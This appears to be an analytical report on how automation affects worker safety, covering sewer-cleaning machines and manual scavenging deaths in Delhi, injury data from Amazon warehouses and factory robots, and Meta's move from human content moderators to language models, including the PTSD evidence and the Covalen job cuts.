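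Late reporting accounts for some of the difference. The National Commission for Safai Karamcharis, the official body for sanitation workers, revises its figures as reports come in. In July the government gave a figure of 47 deaths for 2025. By 20 October the commission had 51 for that year and 31 for 2026 (Pandey, 2026, *31 Sewer And Septic Tank Cleaning Deaths Reported In 2026*). But late reports are unlikely to explain the full gap of 261 deaths over five and a half years.

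The commission has no legal duty to register every death and depends on reports from police, local officials, newspapers and campaigners. Officials have a reason to leave a death out, because acknowledging it may cost the state 3 million rupees. After one fatal accident, Delhi's water board denied employing the men and said they had entered the sewer without permission, but The Patriot reported that a senior police officer doubted this. The campaigners' totals may also include some deaths that fall outside the official definition.

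The government has profiled 89,915 sewer and septic tank workers, which allows a rough estimate of their death rate. The official count since 2021 comes to about 67 deaths a year per 100,000 workers, and the campaigners' count to about 118. The rate for American loggers is 110. Both Indian rates are probably too high, since many of the dead were casual labourers who may not be among the 89,915. If machines replaced all these workers, about 0.7 to 1.2 extra deaths a year per 1,000 people displaced would offset the deaths prevented.

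### What the machines do

A jetting machine is a truck with a pump and a long hose. Scroll describes one at work in Srinivaspuri, in south Delhi:

1. Two workers guide the truck backwards down a crowded lane, under low electric wires.
2. They lift the manhole cover with iron hooks and shovel sludge onto the road by hand.
3. They lower the hose, and the driver turns on the jet.
4. One worker bends over the hole and twists the hose for 15 minutes, pulling hard whenever it sticks.

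The same truck can also push spinning rods through a blockage or lift out silt with a claw. It keeps the workers above ground, but their job is still heavy and filthy.

A jet breaks up the waste, and a suction machine draws it through a wide hose into a tank. Delhi put 32 large "super-suckers" to work on about 110 km of sewers after the 2025 monsoon, according to *Manual scavengers in Delhi remain trapped despite safety schemes and mechanisation push* (Niyogi, 2026). Crews have to block the flow and pump the sewage around the section they are cleaning. They found plastic, building rubble and cow dung in the pipes, along with walls that earlier crews had built to divert the flow and never removed.

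The Bandicoot, a robot from the Kerala company Genrobotics, replaces the person in the manhole. A frame over the opening lowers the robot, which braces its legs against the walls. An operator in the street watches through cameras and steers an arm that scoops waste into a bucket. The robot clears only the chamber below the cover, so a blockage farther along the pipe still needs a jet or rods.

Delhi launched 200 jetting trucks in 2019. Each cost 4 million rupees (about $57,000 at the time) according to Scroll, or nearly 3.5 million according to Firstpost's *Delhi mechanises sewer cleaning*.

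### Where people still go in

Some lanes are too narrow for a truck. An engineer at Delhi's water board told Scroll that the machines could cover 99.9% of the city, though a few lanes are only three feet wide. That figure sounds optimistic, because the area supervisor in the Tigri neighbourhood said in Newslaundry's *200 sewer machines* (2019) that the lanes were getting narrower.

Private septic tanks appear to be a bigger problem. In the two years after Delhi launched its trucks, 20 workers died in the city, 13 in septic tanks and seven in sewers. The water board does not maintain septic tanks, so householders hire whoever will empty them. Many homes have no sewer to connect to. Newslaundry's *Delhi says it has no manual scavengers* (2022) cites a finding that 1,573 of the city's 1,797 unauthorised colonies, neighbourhoods built without official approval, had no sewers in March 2018. Their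 sewage ran into stormwater drains. The people who clean these drains have to stand in sewage, although city agencies insist that the drains have nothing to do with it.

Contractors also do much of the public work. Of 54 workers whose deaths were reviewed, 38 had been hired individually and only five were government employees, according to Chronicle India's *Social Audit Exposes Safety Failures in Sewer Cleaning Deaths*. In 47 cases the workers had neither machines nor safety gear. Azad Mehra, a union leader at Delhi's water board, told Niyogi that the board had hired no permanent sanitation workers in over twenty years. The harm may have moved from public employees to casual labourers, but outsourcing would be the cause rather than the machines, and there are no earlier figures for comparison.

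Public authorities remain involved even when contractors hire the workers. In July 2026, a 28-year-old man died in a sewer during a cleaning operation by the public authority in Noida, near Delhi. Police opened a case against the authority and its contractors, according to Hindustan Times' *28-year-old sanitation worker dies while cleaning sewer in Noida village* (2026).

In other towns, which had no machines, workers did all the cleaning by hand. Bhat lists several, including Kollam in Kerala and Gangtok in Sikkim. Delhi had machines, but in 2019 its expensive super-suckers stood idle because the city had not hired people to run them, according to Times of India's *Delhi* (2019).

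### Who gains from the machines

Before 2019, wealthy contractors owned most of Delhi's sewer-cleaning machines. The water board paid the contractors, who paid their crews. Nobody seems to have published how many sewer workers got jobs on these machines or what happened to the rest.

Delhi's 2019 scheme was meant to turn sanitation workers into owners. It gave preference to them, to families who had lost someone in a sewer, and to other members of the Scheduled Castes and Scheduled Tribes. Each owner paid 400,000 rupees and borrowed the other 3.6 million at 11.1% interest over five years. The water board paid 17.35 rupees for each metre of sewer cleaned. Scroll's figures for a typical truck work out as follows:

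| Item | Rupees per month |
|---|---|
| Payment from the water board | 225,000 to 250,000 |
| Loan repayment | 80,000 |
| Wages for three workers | 50,000 |
| Fuel | 10,000 |
| Management fee and security deposit | 22,500 to 25,000 |
| Maintenance and taxes | the remainder |
| Left for the owner | usually 30,000 to 40,000 |

Few of the owners had cleaned sewers. Of the 189 whose loans were approved, 48 were sanitation workers and eight had lost a relative to the work. The trucks also provided jobs for about 570 drivers and labourers. Scroll estimates that the scheme helped less than 3% of Delhi's sanitation workers, who number at least 30,000.

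The owners had little control over their trucks. A management company hired the crews, did the paperwork and took 5% of the billings. Its managing director was also a leader of the Dalit business association that had promoted the scheme. Ajay Kumar, whose brother had died in a sewer, had received 400,000 rupees by 2021, just enough to cover the standard deposit. "I do not know how much is going where," he said. Preeti, a widow, had received 190,000 rupees. Gurmeet Kaur, whose husband was one of the four men who died at the farmhouse, had received 575,000. Payments had stopped for several months during the pandemic. An owner who kept going until the loan was repaid would be much better off, but there seems to be no published follow-up.

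Bezwada Wilson, who founded the Safai Karmachari Andolan, thinks the government should buy the machines and give them to workers. He told Scroll that the people who empty septic tanks can't pay even ten rupees. The water board's engineer replied that giving trucks away would bring accusations of favouritism. The government could answer that objection by holding a lottery among registered sewer workers.

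The national NAMASTE programme, which began in 2023, reaches far more people but gives each less. It offers safety equipment, training, health insurance and subsidies for buying machines. By April 2026 it had confirmed the details of 89,248 workers, given protective kits to 87,037 and insured more than 76,000, according to News On AIR's *NAMASTE Scheme achieves milestone in advancing dignity and safety of sanitation workers* (2026).

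The government's Press Information Bureau says the programme will transform workers' safety, health and dignity, largely through mechanization. But the distribution of kits and insurance cards does not show whether anyone has stopped entering sewers. Officially, 3,628 of Delhi's 3,649 registered workers have received kits, yet Niyogi found that even registered workers lacked the promised protection. Wilson says deaths have risen since the programme started, while the official count fell from 88 in 2022 to 51 in 2025. Many deaths may be missing from the official count, so neither the rise nor the fall is certain.

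Nobody appears to have published an evaluation of whether NAMASTE or Delhi's sewer-cleaning trucks raised incomes, reduced stigma or helped people into other work. Giving Dalit families priority for sewer machines may raise their incomes, but it also keeps sewer work in the same castes.

### Technology, enforcement or cheap labour?

A lack of technology explains only some of the deaths. Suction trucks can empty many septic tanks from the street, and most of the Delhi deaths after the 2019 launch were in septic tanks. Mehra argues that the city's drains are too deep for suction machines and that only a new sewer system would make manual cleaning unnecessary. Suction alone can't lift water more than about ten metres, but machines that draw in a fast stream of air can lift sludge from deeper. His argument also doesn't explain why 47 of the 54 workers in the review had neither a machine nor safety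 gear.

Cheap labour explains more of why people still clean sewers by hand. The monthly loan repayment on a Delhi sewer-cleaning truck would have covered the monthly wages of nearly five of its crew. The truck may clean more than five people could, but a contractor with a short job and no truck will find it cheaper to send someone into the sewer. Mehra says the water board also saves money by using contractors, because it would have to pay permanent staff the minimum wage.

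The workers accept these terms because their other options are worse. Jony has cleaned Delhi's sewers for ten years and is losing his sense of smell. He told Niyogi that factory work nearby has longer hours and pays much less, and that if he refused a job, someone else would take it. If a machine replaced him, he would be safer but would probably earn less.

Compensation does little to change the contractor's incentives. At the death rates estimated above, 3 million rupees per death comes to between 2,000 and 3,600 rupees per worker a year. Each member of a Delhi truck crew earned about 200,000 rupees a year, so even paying for every death would raise a contractor's labour costs by less than 2%. But the state is supposed to pay, and by October 2026 it had paid in full for only nine of that year's 31 recorded deaths.

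Prosecution could be a stronger deterrent, but it is uncommon. The Wire reports that police registered 193 cases of hazardous cleaning over about five years. Officials recorded 332 deaths over a similar period. One case can cover several deaths, but the work is illegal even when nobody dies, so there should also be many cases without a death.

Weak enforcement is therefore the main obstacle to ending the work in public sewers, because it lets contractors keep using cheap labour where a machine would do. Cancelling contracts and prosecuting whoever ordered the work would be a much stronger deterrent. Enforcement would be harder for private septic tanks, since police can't watch every household. There, a cheap public pumping service would probably save more lives than a robot. In 2021, Delhi's water board was planning to buy 200 trucks for this purpose.

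## Warehouse and factory robots: what happens to injuries

Amazon has installed large numbers of robots in its American warehouses, whereas Delhi's sewer workers rarely got the machines meant to protect them. Amazon must also report each site's injuries to the government, so researchers can compare warehouses with and without robots. These comparisons give the best measurements of harm among workers who remain after automation. Robots at Amazon seem to have prevented some serious accidents while causing many more strains and sprains. Industrial robots in factories have a better injury record, but drug and alcohol deaths rose in the parts of the United States most exposed to them.

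### How a robotic warehouse works

In a traditional warehouse, pickers walk along the shelves and collect the items customers have ordered. Robert Morua, now a manager at Amazon, told GeekWire that he used to walk 20 miles a night. In a robotic warehouse, the picker stands at a fixed workstation, and low wheeled robots bring the shelves there. The picker takes out an item, puts it in a container and turns to the next shelf.

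Robots remove the walking and some of the lifting, but walking also gave pickers' arms and backs a rest between items. George Mason University's *Warehouse automation hasn't made workers safer* (2025) cites online posts in which workers at robotic sites called the job "not physically exhausting" and better than work at the older warehouses. They also described targets sometimes two to three times as high, and a routine so repetitive that some burned out. Someone who picks three times as many items reaches and twists about three times as often, so a movement that was harmless at the old pace may now injure a shoulder.

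### Fewer severe injuries, more minor ones

*Lucy and the Chocolate Factory* (Burtch, Greenwood and Ravindran, 2025) compared robotic and traditional Amazon warehouses, using yearly injury records from 141 sites between 2016 and 2020. An injury counted as severe if the worker missed days of work. Robotic warehouses had 40% fewer severe injuries, such as broken bones and bad falls, but 77% more non-severe ones, such as sprains and repetitive strain.

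Robots would increase total injuries unless severe ones made up about two thirds of injuries at a traditional warehouse. Severe injuries made up only 40% across Amazon's American sites in 2020, and with that mix, robots would increase the total by about 30%. This could still be an improvement, because a broken leg is much worse than a sprained wrist.

Burtch and colleagues attribute at least part of the rise in minor injuries to the faster pace. Their best evidence comes from Prime Day and Black Friday, when orders surge. Sprains and strains rose more than cuts, bruises and fractures did, and this difference was larger at robotic warehouses. A faster pace at the workstation explains that pattern better than the longer hours and new recruits that busy weeks bring, which could raise injuries of every kind at every warehouse.

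The overall comparison is less secure. Amazon didn't choose at random which warehouses got robots, and robotic sites may differ in age, size or the goods they handle. Whether an injury counts as severe also depends partly on the employer. If a manager finds a desk job for a picker with an injured back, the picker misses no work and the injury counts as non-severe. If robotic sites offered this "light duty" more often, they would record fewer severe injuries and more non-severe ones, even if the same injuries occurred.

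### Amazon's figures and its critics

According to Amazon's newest figures, injuries in its US warehouses that needed more than first aid fell by 16% in 2025 and were 39% lower than in 2019. Injuries that kept people off work were 79% lower than in 2019 but did not change in 2025. Amazon partly credits robots that lift and sort packages or move heavy carts. These robots take over the strenuous movement, unlike those that bring shelves to a picker. Amazon announced several of them after 2020, so the study by Burtch and colleagues doesn't cover those.

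The Strategic Organizing Center, a coalition of American unions, is much more critical. Its report *Failure to Deliver* (2025) analyses the reports that Amazon sent to the federal safety regulator for its warehouses and delivery sites. The table gives injuries per 100 full-time workers.

| Year | Lost time | Light duty | Other | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | 2.6 | 3.3 | 0.6 | 6.6 |
| 2021 | 2.4 | 4.5 | 0.9 | 7.9 |
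| 2022 | 1.7 | 4.9 | 0.4 | 6.9 |
| 2023 | 1.4 | 4.8 | 0.4 | 6.5 |
| 2024 | 1.2 | 4.5 | 0.4 | 6.0 |

Lost-time injuries fell by more than half over these four years, while light-duty injuries rose by about a third. Some of the drop in lost-time injuries may therefore come from giving injured people other tasks rather than preventing injuries. Light duty is usually better for a worker than weeks at home, but it doesn't mean the injury was trivial. Amazon's workers spent 1.69 million days on light duty in 2024, or about 46 days for every injury that led to light duty or lost time.

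Amazon and the unions both calculate the change correctly, but each also starts from the year that suits its case. Amazon starts from 2019, when its injury rate reached 8.7 per 100 workers, according to The Star's *Amazon claims warehouses are getting safer. Critics say progress is too slow* (2025). The unions start from 2020, when the rate was unusually low, and find a fall of only 9% by 2024.

The 2025 results answer part of the unions' criticism. Lost-time injuries stayed flat in Amazon's warehouses that year, so the 16% drop in the total injury rate must have come from light-duty and other cases. The Strategic Organizing Center put the total rate in these warehouses at 6.2 for 2024, and a 16% drop would bring it to about 5.2 in 2025. That is still about 40% above the 3.7 that other companies' warehouses recorded in 2024.

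Amazon disputes these comparisons. A representative told The Nation (2024) that the reporting categories are "subjective" and that competitors file their injuries under different industry codes. Differences in how companies classify injuries could explain why Amazon has three times as many light-duty cases as other warehouses but fewer lost-time cases. These differences don't explain Amazon's higher total, unless competitors leave more injuries out of their records or report their more dangerous sites under other codes.

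Amazon's records may be incomplete too. A US Senate committee led by Bernie Sanders reported in December 2024 that the company avoided sending injured workers to outside doctors, which can keep an injury off the official record. Amazon rejected the report, and its spokesperson pointed out that a Washington State judge had dismissed citations accusing it of putting workers at risk (Axios, *Amazon manipulates worker injury data, Senate panel's probe alleges*, 2024).

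### Factory robots in the United States

Gihleb, Giuntella and colleagues (2022), in *Industrial Robots, Workers' Safety, and Health*, studied machines that weld, paint, assemble and carry materials, mostly in manufacturing. Nobody had counted the robots in each American town, so they estimated exposure for each commuting zone, an area within which most people both live and work:

exposure = sum over all industries of (industry's share of local jobs in 1990 × robots per 1,000 workers in that industry nationally)

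If 5% of a zone's workers made cars, car makers nationally had 40 robots per 1,000 workers, and the zone's other industries had none, the zone's exposure would be 2 robots per 1,000 workers. American factories might have bought robots for reasons that also affected injuries, such as a shortage of experienced staff. To reduce this problem, Gihleb and colleagues used only the part of exposure they could predict from robot adoption in the same industries in nine European countries.

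They combined this measure with injury reports from about 80,000 workplaces a year between 2005 and 2011. An increase of 1.34 robots per 1,000 workers (one standard deviation) reduced injuries by 1.2 per 100 full-time workers, or 16% of the average. The reduction was 28% in manufacturing, with no clear effect in industries that use few robots. Places that later gained more robots had not already been getting safer in the late 1990s. The actual increase over the six years was only 0.37 robots per 1,000 workers, which would have cut the injury rate by about 5%.

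Injuries that kept people off work did not fall measurably, though the data on them may be less reliable than the rest. Most of the reduction was in injuries that moved workers to restricted duty or another job, which became more common at Amazon. The difference is likely because a factory robot often makes the repetitive movement itself, while a robot that brings shelves to a worker leaves that movement to the worker and makes it more frequent.

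A plant's injury rate can fall without the remaining workers becoming any safer. Suppose a plant has 50 welders, who have 10 injuries per 100 workers a year, and 50 inspectors, who have 2. Its overall rate is 6. If robots replace all the welders, the rate falls to 2, even though the inspectors' jobs haven't changed. Gihleb and colleagues found that robots reduced the share of people in very physical jobs by about 6%, but this could have happened because work became easier or because the hardest jobs were lost.

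### Drug deaths and mental health

The same increase in exposure raised deaths from drug and alcohol abuse by 10.5%. It also raised the number of days of poor mental health people reported by 15%, from an average of 3.7 a month. The actual growth in robots over the six years would account for increases of about 3% in these deaths and 4% in days of poor mental health. Gihleb and colleagues think the most likely cause is the fear and financial pressure that robots bring to a local job market. They found no clear effect on suicide, but had suicide figures for only a minority of counties.

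In *Death by Robots?*, O'Brien, Bair and Venkataramani (2022) studied an earlier period, 1993 to 2007. They found that automation raised deaths from all causes among men and women aged 45 to 54. They also link it to more drug overdoses, suicides, homicides and deaths from heart disease, though the pattern varies with age and sex.

#### What area-level data can show

Both studies compare places, so neither can show whether anyone who died had ever worked near a robot. The dead may have included displaced workers, people still at the factory, or a bar owner whose customers had left town. Within the same area, the people who became safer at work may not have overlapped at all with those who became more likely to take drugs.

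Migration can also distort an area's death rate. If healthy young adults leave a declining area, its death rate rises even if no one who stays is worse off. People who lose a factory job may also move away and later die of harm that began with the job loss, and the area's death rate then misses those deaths.

Area-level data are still useful because they include people whom a survey of displaced workers would miss, such as the shopkeepers in the coal towns. Together with the method based on European robots, they give fairly good evidence that automation harmed some American communities. Measuring how much of this harm comes from losing a job requires data on individuals.

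### What happened in Germany

Germany had many more robots per worker than the United States, but the damage to mental health did not appear there. Gihleb and colleagues followed 6,228 German workers between 1994 and 2016 and measured each worker's exposure to robots by the industry they worked in at the start of the study. The same people answered every year, so the researchers could compare each person with themselves at lower levels of exposure. An increase of one standard deviation in exposure reduced the chance of having a disability by 5% and of doing very physical work by 4%. It had no clear effect on satisfaction with work or life.

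They also repeated the analysis using the occupation people had trained for at school, long before anyone could know where robots would be used. In this version, disability fell by 29% and job satisfaction rose by 5%, but the estimates are less precise.

The contrast with the United States is weaker than it looks. The American results include deaths, while the German survey was too small for a study of causes of death. Gihleb and colleagues also cite a study by Ana Abeliansky and Matthias Beulmann that used similar German data and did find a decline in mental health.

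### Robots and the meaning of work

Even a safe, secure job can get worse in ways that injury records don't show. *Robots, Meaning, and Self-Determination* (Nikolova, Cnossen and Nikolaev, 2023) combined workers' survey answers with robot numbers for 14 industries in 20 European countries between 2005 and 2021. Where robots became more common, workers found their jobs less meaningful and felt they had less freedom to decide how to do them.

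Doubling the number of robots lowered the meaningfulness of work by only 0.9%, but the effect could be larger in an industry that has few robots now. If food manufacturers used as many as car makers do, meaningfulness would fall by 6.8% and autonomy by 7.5%, according to HCAMag's *Robots reduce meaningfulness, autonomy*. These figures are much less certain because they assume a level of robot use that food manufacturers have not reached. Nikolova told another outlet that robots can leave people with less contact with colleagues and fewer problems to solve.

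An earlier version of *Robots, meaning, and self-determination* found that workers' sense of competence did not decline. They apparently cared less about their jobs but still felt they were good at them. As with injuries, some of the change may come from a change in who works there. If robots replaced the craftsmen who most enjoyed their work, the average would fall even if the remaining workers felt the same as before.

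### Quotas, job security and a say in the design

Work quotas probably explain much of the difference between Amazon's warehouses and the factories. In 2020 Amazon relaxed its production targets to allow for Covid precautions, and injuries fell sharply, according to the Strategic Organizing Center's account of the Senate report. Internal researchers recommended easing the pressure permanently, but managers mostly refused because they didn't want to slow production. The injury rate rose from 6.6 in 2020 to 7.9 in 2021. Amazon says the Senate committee relied on an internal analysis, Soteria, that has since been debunked. The pandemic also changed staffing, orders and perhaps reporting, so the timing alone doesn't prove that quotas caused the change in injuries.

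In a survey of Amazon workers, those who struggled to keep up were more likely to have been hurt, although 63% of workers agreed that Amazon made safety a high priority (Fortune, 2023). Some of this link may run the other way, because an injury makes it harder to keep up. Still, together with the strains on Prime Day, the survey is fairly strong evidence that the quota causes some of the harm. An employer could lower the quota and keep the robots, just as a mine can control the dust and keep its cutting machine.

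Job security is the most plausible reason for the better mental health results in Germany. Gihleb and colleagues cite research by Wolfgang Dauth and others which found that German factories mostly kept and retrained their existing workers and hired fewer young people. Some of the burden therefore fell on school leavers who would otherwise have had factory jobs, though new service jobs replaced many of those lost. American workers had more reason to fear robots, because losing a job can also mean losing health insurance. The United States also had an opioid epidemic in these years and Germany did not, which could explain much of the difference in drug deaths.

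Worker representation may have helped too. German employees can elect works councils, which have legal rights over monitoring technology and must be consulted about dismissals. But Germany differs from the United States in so many ways that comparing them can't isolate the effect of works councils. The MIT professor Thomas Kochan, quoted by OnLabor, argues that companies should design the technology and the work together instead of fitting people around a finished machine. The Tavistock researchers reached a very similar conclusion about coal mines in the 1950s.

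New York may soon provide more direct evidence. In October 2026 a coalition of unions and community groups asked the state's labour department to investigate Amazon (International Brotherhood of Teamsters, *Coalition Demands New York Department of Labor Investigate Amazon Safety Violations*, 2026). Union members at one warehouse have already won a state investigation (Open Society Foundations, *How Union Members Organized to Hold Amazon Accountable*). If the state made Amazon lower its quotas there, researchers could compare injuries with those at similar robotic warehouses elsewhere that kept the old pace.

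## Content moderation: less exposure to horror, and fewer jobs

Amazon's robots spare pickers the walking but not the reaching and twisting. In content moderation the hazard is the material itself, so software that judges a post before anyone sees it removes the danger for that post. This makes the humanitarian case for automating moderation unusually strong. In 2026 Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, gave much of this work to language models, the technology behind chatbots. One of its contractors in Dublin put hundreds of jobs at risk, and former moderators in Kenya say moderating has left them with lasting psychological harm.

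### How a post reaches a moderator

A post can go through four stages:

1. Software scans the post when the user uploads it. It looks for copies of material the platform has already banned and estimates how likely the post is to break a rule.
2. If the software is confident that the post breaks a rule, it removes it. TikTok said in 2024 that automated technologies removed 80% of the content that broke its rules, according to the London newsroom TBIJ (2025).
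3. If the software is unsure, or a user reports the post, it joins a queue for a human moderator, who decides whether it stays up. Platforms also use these decisions to train their software, according to Zeale's *Reports detail conditions for Kenyan workers training AI and moderating content*.
4. If the person who posted it appeals, a human moderator has usually made the final decision.

Meta removed more than 20 million violent and graphic posts in the second quarter of 2025, 97% of them before they reached users, according to *The Repost* (2026), a newsletter from RMIT, an Australian university. The other 3%, about 600,000 posts, reached users before Meta removed them. Software probably found most of the 97%, but moderators may still have had to look at them, because software also sends posts to moderators for review.

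Some of the posts that moderators review show murder, suicide, torture and the sexual abuse of children. Moderators assess between 700 and 2,000 items a day, according to an estimate cited by the psychologists Lewitzka and Takarangi (2026), which allows 14 to 41 seconds for each item in an eight-hour shift. Moderators in India handle around 1,500 items a shift, or one every 19 seconds, according to the University of Queensland (2025). Users can scroll past a disturbing video, but moderators must "watch the video to the end" to find exactly where it breaks a rule, according to a former Facebook moderator quoted by RMIT.

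Most moderators work for contractors rather than for the platform. *In Nairobi's Silicon Savanna, African workers are taking on Big Tech* (Hellerstein, 2023) gives an estimate of 100,000 outsourced moderators worldwide. Those reviewing Facebook posts in Nairobi earned 60,000 shillings a month, or $414, according to ABC News' *Facebook loses jurisdiction appeal in Kenyan court*. The moderators say this came to about $2.20 an hour, while colleagues in Europe and the United States got $18 to $20. In Ghana, TBIJ found a base wage of £65 a month. Meta says it requires its contractors to pay fairly.

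### How many moderators become ill

In 2020 Facebook agreed to pay $52 million to American moderators who had sued it as a group, according to Africanews' *Kenyan Facebook moderators accuse Meta of not negotiating sincerely* (2023). It also agreed to provide counselling. The settlement doesn't show how many moderators were ill, because it came before a trial could test the medical evidence.

More detailed evidence comes from the Kenyan case, which involves 185 people who moderated Facebook posts for the contractor Sama between 2019 and 2023. Stockwell (2024), in *Facebook inflicted 'lifelong trauma' on Kenyan content moderators, campaigners say*, reports that Ian Kanyanya, head of mental health services at Kenyatta National Hospital, assessed 144 of them. He classed 81% as having severe post-traumatic stress disorder (PTSD), in which people relive terrible events through nightmares and flashbacks.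 One woman had become afraid of dotted patterns after seeing a picture of maggots crawling out of a decomposing hand.

RMIT reports that 140 people had severe PTSD, but 81% of 144 is about 117. Martha Dark of Foxglove, a British non-profit that supports the case, says the work gives "almost everyone" who does it lifelong PTSD. Kanyanya's sample can't support that claim, because all 144 people had volunteered for the assessment, were suing for compensation and had lost their jobs, and there was no comparison group. Even if none of the 41 claimants who weren't assessed had severe PTSD, though, the rate among all the claimants would be 63%.

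A survey of people still in the job found much less illness. Of 160 moderators at one international company that serves the entertainment industry, just over a quarter had moderate to severe psychological distress, according to Middlesex University's *New MDX study reveals impact of moderating harmful online content* (2025). The company had a dedicated wellbeing service, which many moderators elsewhere lack, and those who coped worst may already have left. General distress is also a broader measure than PTSD, so the two percentages aren't directly comparable.

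In *Impact of moderate severity content on moderator well being*, the contractor TaskUs found no significant harm among its own moderators. TaskUs sells moderation, so it has an interest in this result, but the finding is believable because the study concerned political abuse, bullying and harassment rather than killings. Together, the studies suggest that the danger depends heavily on what a moderator has to watch. Researchers would need to follow a random group of new recruits, including those who quit, to measure how common the damage is.

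Lewitzka and Takarangi use a simulated moderation task that consistently makes people more anxious and lowers their mood. In three related experiments, *The role of decision making in the negative impact of content moderation* (2026) compared people who judged disturbing images with people who only looked at them or did another task. Judging the images did not add to the harm, and in one experiment the passive viewers felt worse. The harm seems to come from seeing the material, so a model that recommends a verdict would not protect a person who still has to check the video.

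### What blurring and greyscale achieve

Meta lets moderators blur graphic images or turn them black and white. Lewitzka and Takarangi tested whether this helps. They recruited 309 people online and showed each person 32 images, 24 of them disturbing. A third, chosen at random, saw the images blurred, a third saw them in greyscale and a third saw them unchanged. Neither change reduced anxiety, low mood or the number of times the images came back to people's minds.

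In a second experiment, 365 people could choose the format. They chose blur only 14% of the time and greyscale 16%, and those who chose either were no better off. People may have imagined the details that the blur hid. For example, a blurred picture of someone asleep on the ground can look like a corpse.

These were short sessions with still images, so they can't rule out a benefit over months of real work. Lewitzka and Takarangi also describe a 2019 trial in which working moderators reviewed unmodified images for two weeks and modified ones for the next two. The 76 who switched to greyscale reported more positive feelings, while the 37 who switched to blur reported fewer and found the blur frustrating. Negative feelings did not change in either group, though the trial was too small to detect a modest effect.

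Mental techniques have done no better. Some guides for journalists recommend imagining a sheet of bulletproof glass in front of the screen. *No evidence of protection* (McDonough, Lewitzka and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 202 people and found that it made no difference.

The wellbeing service in the Middlesex survey seemed to improve moderators' mental health, and an employer can also give each person less to watch. When Sama's Nairobi hub closed, it had 260 moderators. Hiring another 260 at the same wage would have halved what each one saw and added about $1.3 million a year in pay. Nobody knows whether half the exposure would do half the damage, but Meta, which made a net profit of $62 billion in 2024, could have afforded to try it. A humanitarian case for automation should therefore compare the model with a better-staffed and better-supported team, as well as with the job as it was.

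### How language models took over

In 2022 an expert told TBIJ that using AI to moderate videos would need too much computing power to be affordable. Older software also had trouble with satire and new slang because it had learned to recognize patterns in past examples. A language model can process the platform's written rules along with the post and the conversation around it. According to heise's *Meta increasingly relies on AI moderation instead of human reviewers* (2026), Meta trained its models partly on human reviewers' decisions in appeals, so the reviewers helped build the systems that are replacing them.

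Meta (2026) announced in March that it would introduce these systems over the next few years, wherever they consistently did better than its current methods. It would also rely less on outside contractors, which include Accenture, according to Bloomberg Law's *Meta to Reduce Role of Outside Content Moderators in Favor of AI* (2026). People would still make the most serious decisions, such as those about reports to the police and appeals over disabled accounts. The table lists the main results from Meta's early tests.

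| Problem | Result, according to Meta |
|---|---|
| Scams that steal login details | stopped 5,000 attempts a day that no review team had caught |
| Accounts impersonating celebrities | user reports about the most impersonated down by over 80% |
| Adult sexual solicitation | found twice as much as review teams, with over 60% fewer mistakes |
| Ads with scams and other serious violations | 7% fewer views |

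These gains are useful, but they are mostly about fraud. None concerns murder, suicide or child abuse, the material that Kanyanya's patients described.

By June 2026, language models had replaced about half of Meta's human review requests that year, the Financial Times reported. Meta planned for them to handle 90% of requests for some types of content by December. In Meta's internal tests, the models made 13% fewer errors than people and found 10% more violations.

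### Health, cost and accuracy

Meta gives accuracy, rather than protecting moderators, as its main reason for the change. Its March announcement listed "repetitive reviews of graphic content" among the tasks better suited to technology, but did not mention the reviewers' health. The Financial Times' informants said Meta wants the savings to help pay for its investments in AI, which Meta denies. They put the savings at billions of dollars a year, according to ifeng's *Meta被曝使用AI取代人工审核员 大模型已接管50%请求* (2026), a Chinese summary of the Financial Times report.

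Savings on that scale could not come from wages like those in Nairobi alone. If all 100,000 outsourced moderators worldwide earned $414 a month, their combined pay would total about $500 million a year, and only some of them work for Meta. Most of the savings must come from the wages of better-paid reviewers or from other costs, such as contractors' fees.

A moderator who no longer has to watch a beheading benefits even if the company automated the work to cut costs, just as the knitters in Bangladesh gained from machines that their employers bought to save money. But the motive may affect who benefits. A company trying to protect its reviewers would automate the most disturbing queues first, whereas one trying to save money has most to gain from automating work done in Dublin. It could leave low-paid moderators in Africa and India at their screens for longer, much as cheap labour has kept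 men in Delhi's sewers.

### Is the remaining queue worse?

Replacing half the review requests does not necessarily halve anyone's exposure. Suppose 100 moderators each review 1,000 posts a day, and 10% of the posts are graphic. A model then takes over half of all the posts, and the company dismisses half of the moderators. What happens to the other half depends on which posts the model takes:

| | Before | Model takes 80% of graphic posts | Model takes 20% of graphic posts |
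|---|---|---|---|
| Moderators | 100 | 50 | 50 |
| Posts they review per day | 100,000 | 50,000 | 50,000 |
| Graphic posts among these | 10,000 | 2,000 | 8,000 |
| Graphic posts per moderator | 100 | 40 | 160 |

In the last column, people see 20% fewer graphic posts in total, but each remaining moderator sees 60% more. The company could truthfully report less exposure even though the job had become worse, as in the hypothetical mine where the machine raised more dust. Harmless posts may also give moderators a rest between the bad ones, as walking did for warehouse pickers.

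Automation could make the queue left for human moderators more disturbing or less. Lewitzka and Takarangi write that software already removes most violations and leaves people the "more nuanced" ones, and they give torture as an example. Meta is also keeping reports to the police for people, and these probably include some of the worst material on the platform. But Meta says it wants models to take over repetitive graphic reviews, and software can block copies of a known execution video without anyone watching it again. The fear of a more disturbing queue is therefore reasonable but untested. Meta could test it by publishing how many graphic posts each moderator saw before and after the change.

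Some of the exposure also moves to the people who label harmful material to train the models.

### The jobs in Dublin

On 27 April 2026 Covalen, a contractor that moderates content and trains AI for Meta, told staff in Dublin that 720 jobs were at risk. That was more than a third of its roughly 2,000 jobs there, according to Eurofound's *Covalen, Internal restructuring in Ireland* (2026). An earlier round of cuts had put 400 jobs at risk and ended in about 300 redundancies, according to RTÉ's *Covalen informs Government of threatened job cuts* (2026).

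Moderators were a minority of those at risk. The Irish news site The Journal reported that more than 500 of the 720 jobs were in AI annotation, which leaves at most about 220 for moderation, quality checks and management. Eurofound connects the cuts to Meta's plan to use fewer outside moderators. Covalen blamed "business conditions", and the Communications Workers' Union blamed Meta's spending on AI. The use of models to review posts is a more plausible cause of the moderation job losses than of the annotation job losses.

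Covalen's staff went on strike in January and again in May, partly over redundancy pay. Irish law guarantees a payment only to employees with at least two years' service, who get two weeks' pay for each year plus one extra week, up to a weekly limit. Newer recruits get nothing unless the employer chooses to pay them. The union called for "fair and substantial" packages and asked Meta to drop a six-month "cooling-off" period that keeps former staff from working for its other contractors, the companies most likely to want their experience.

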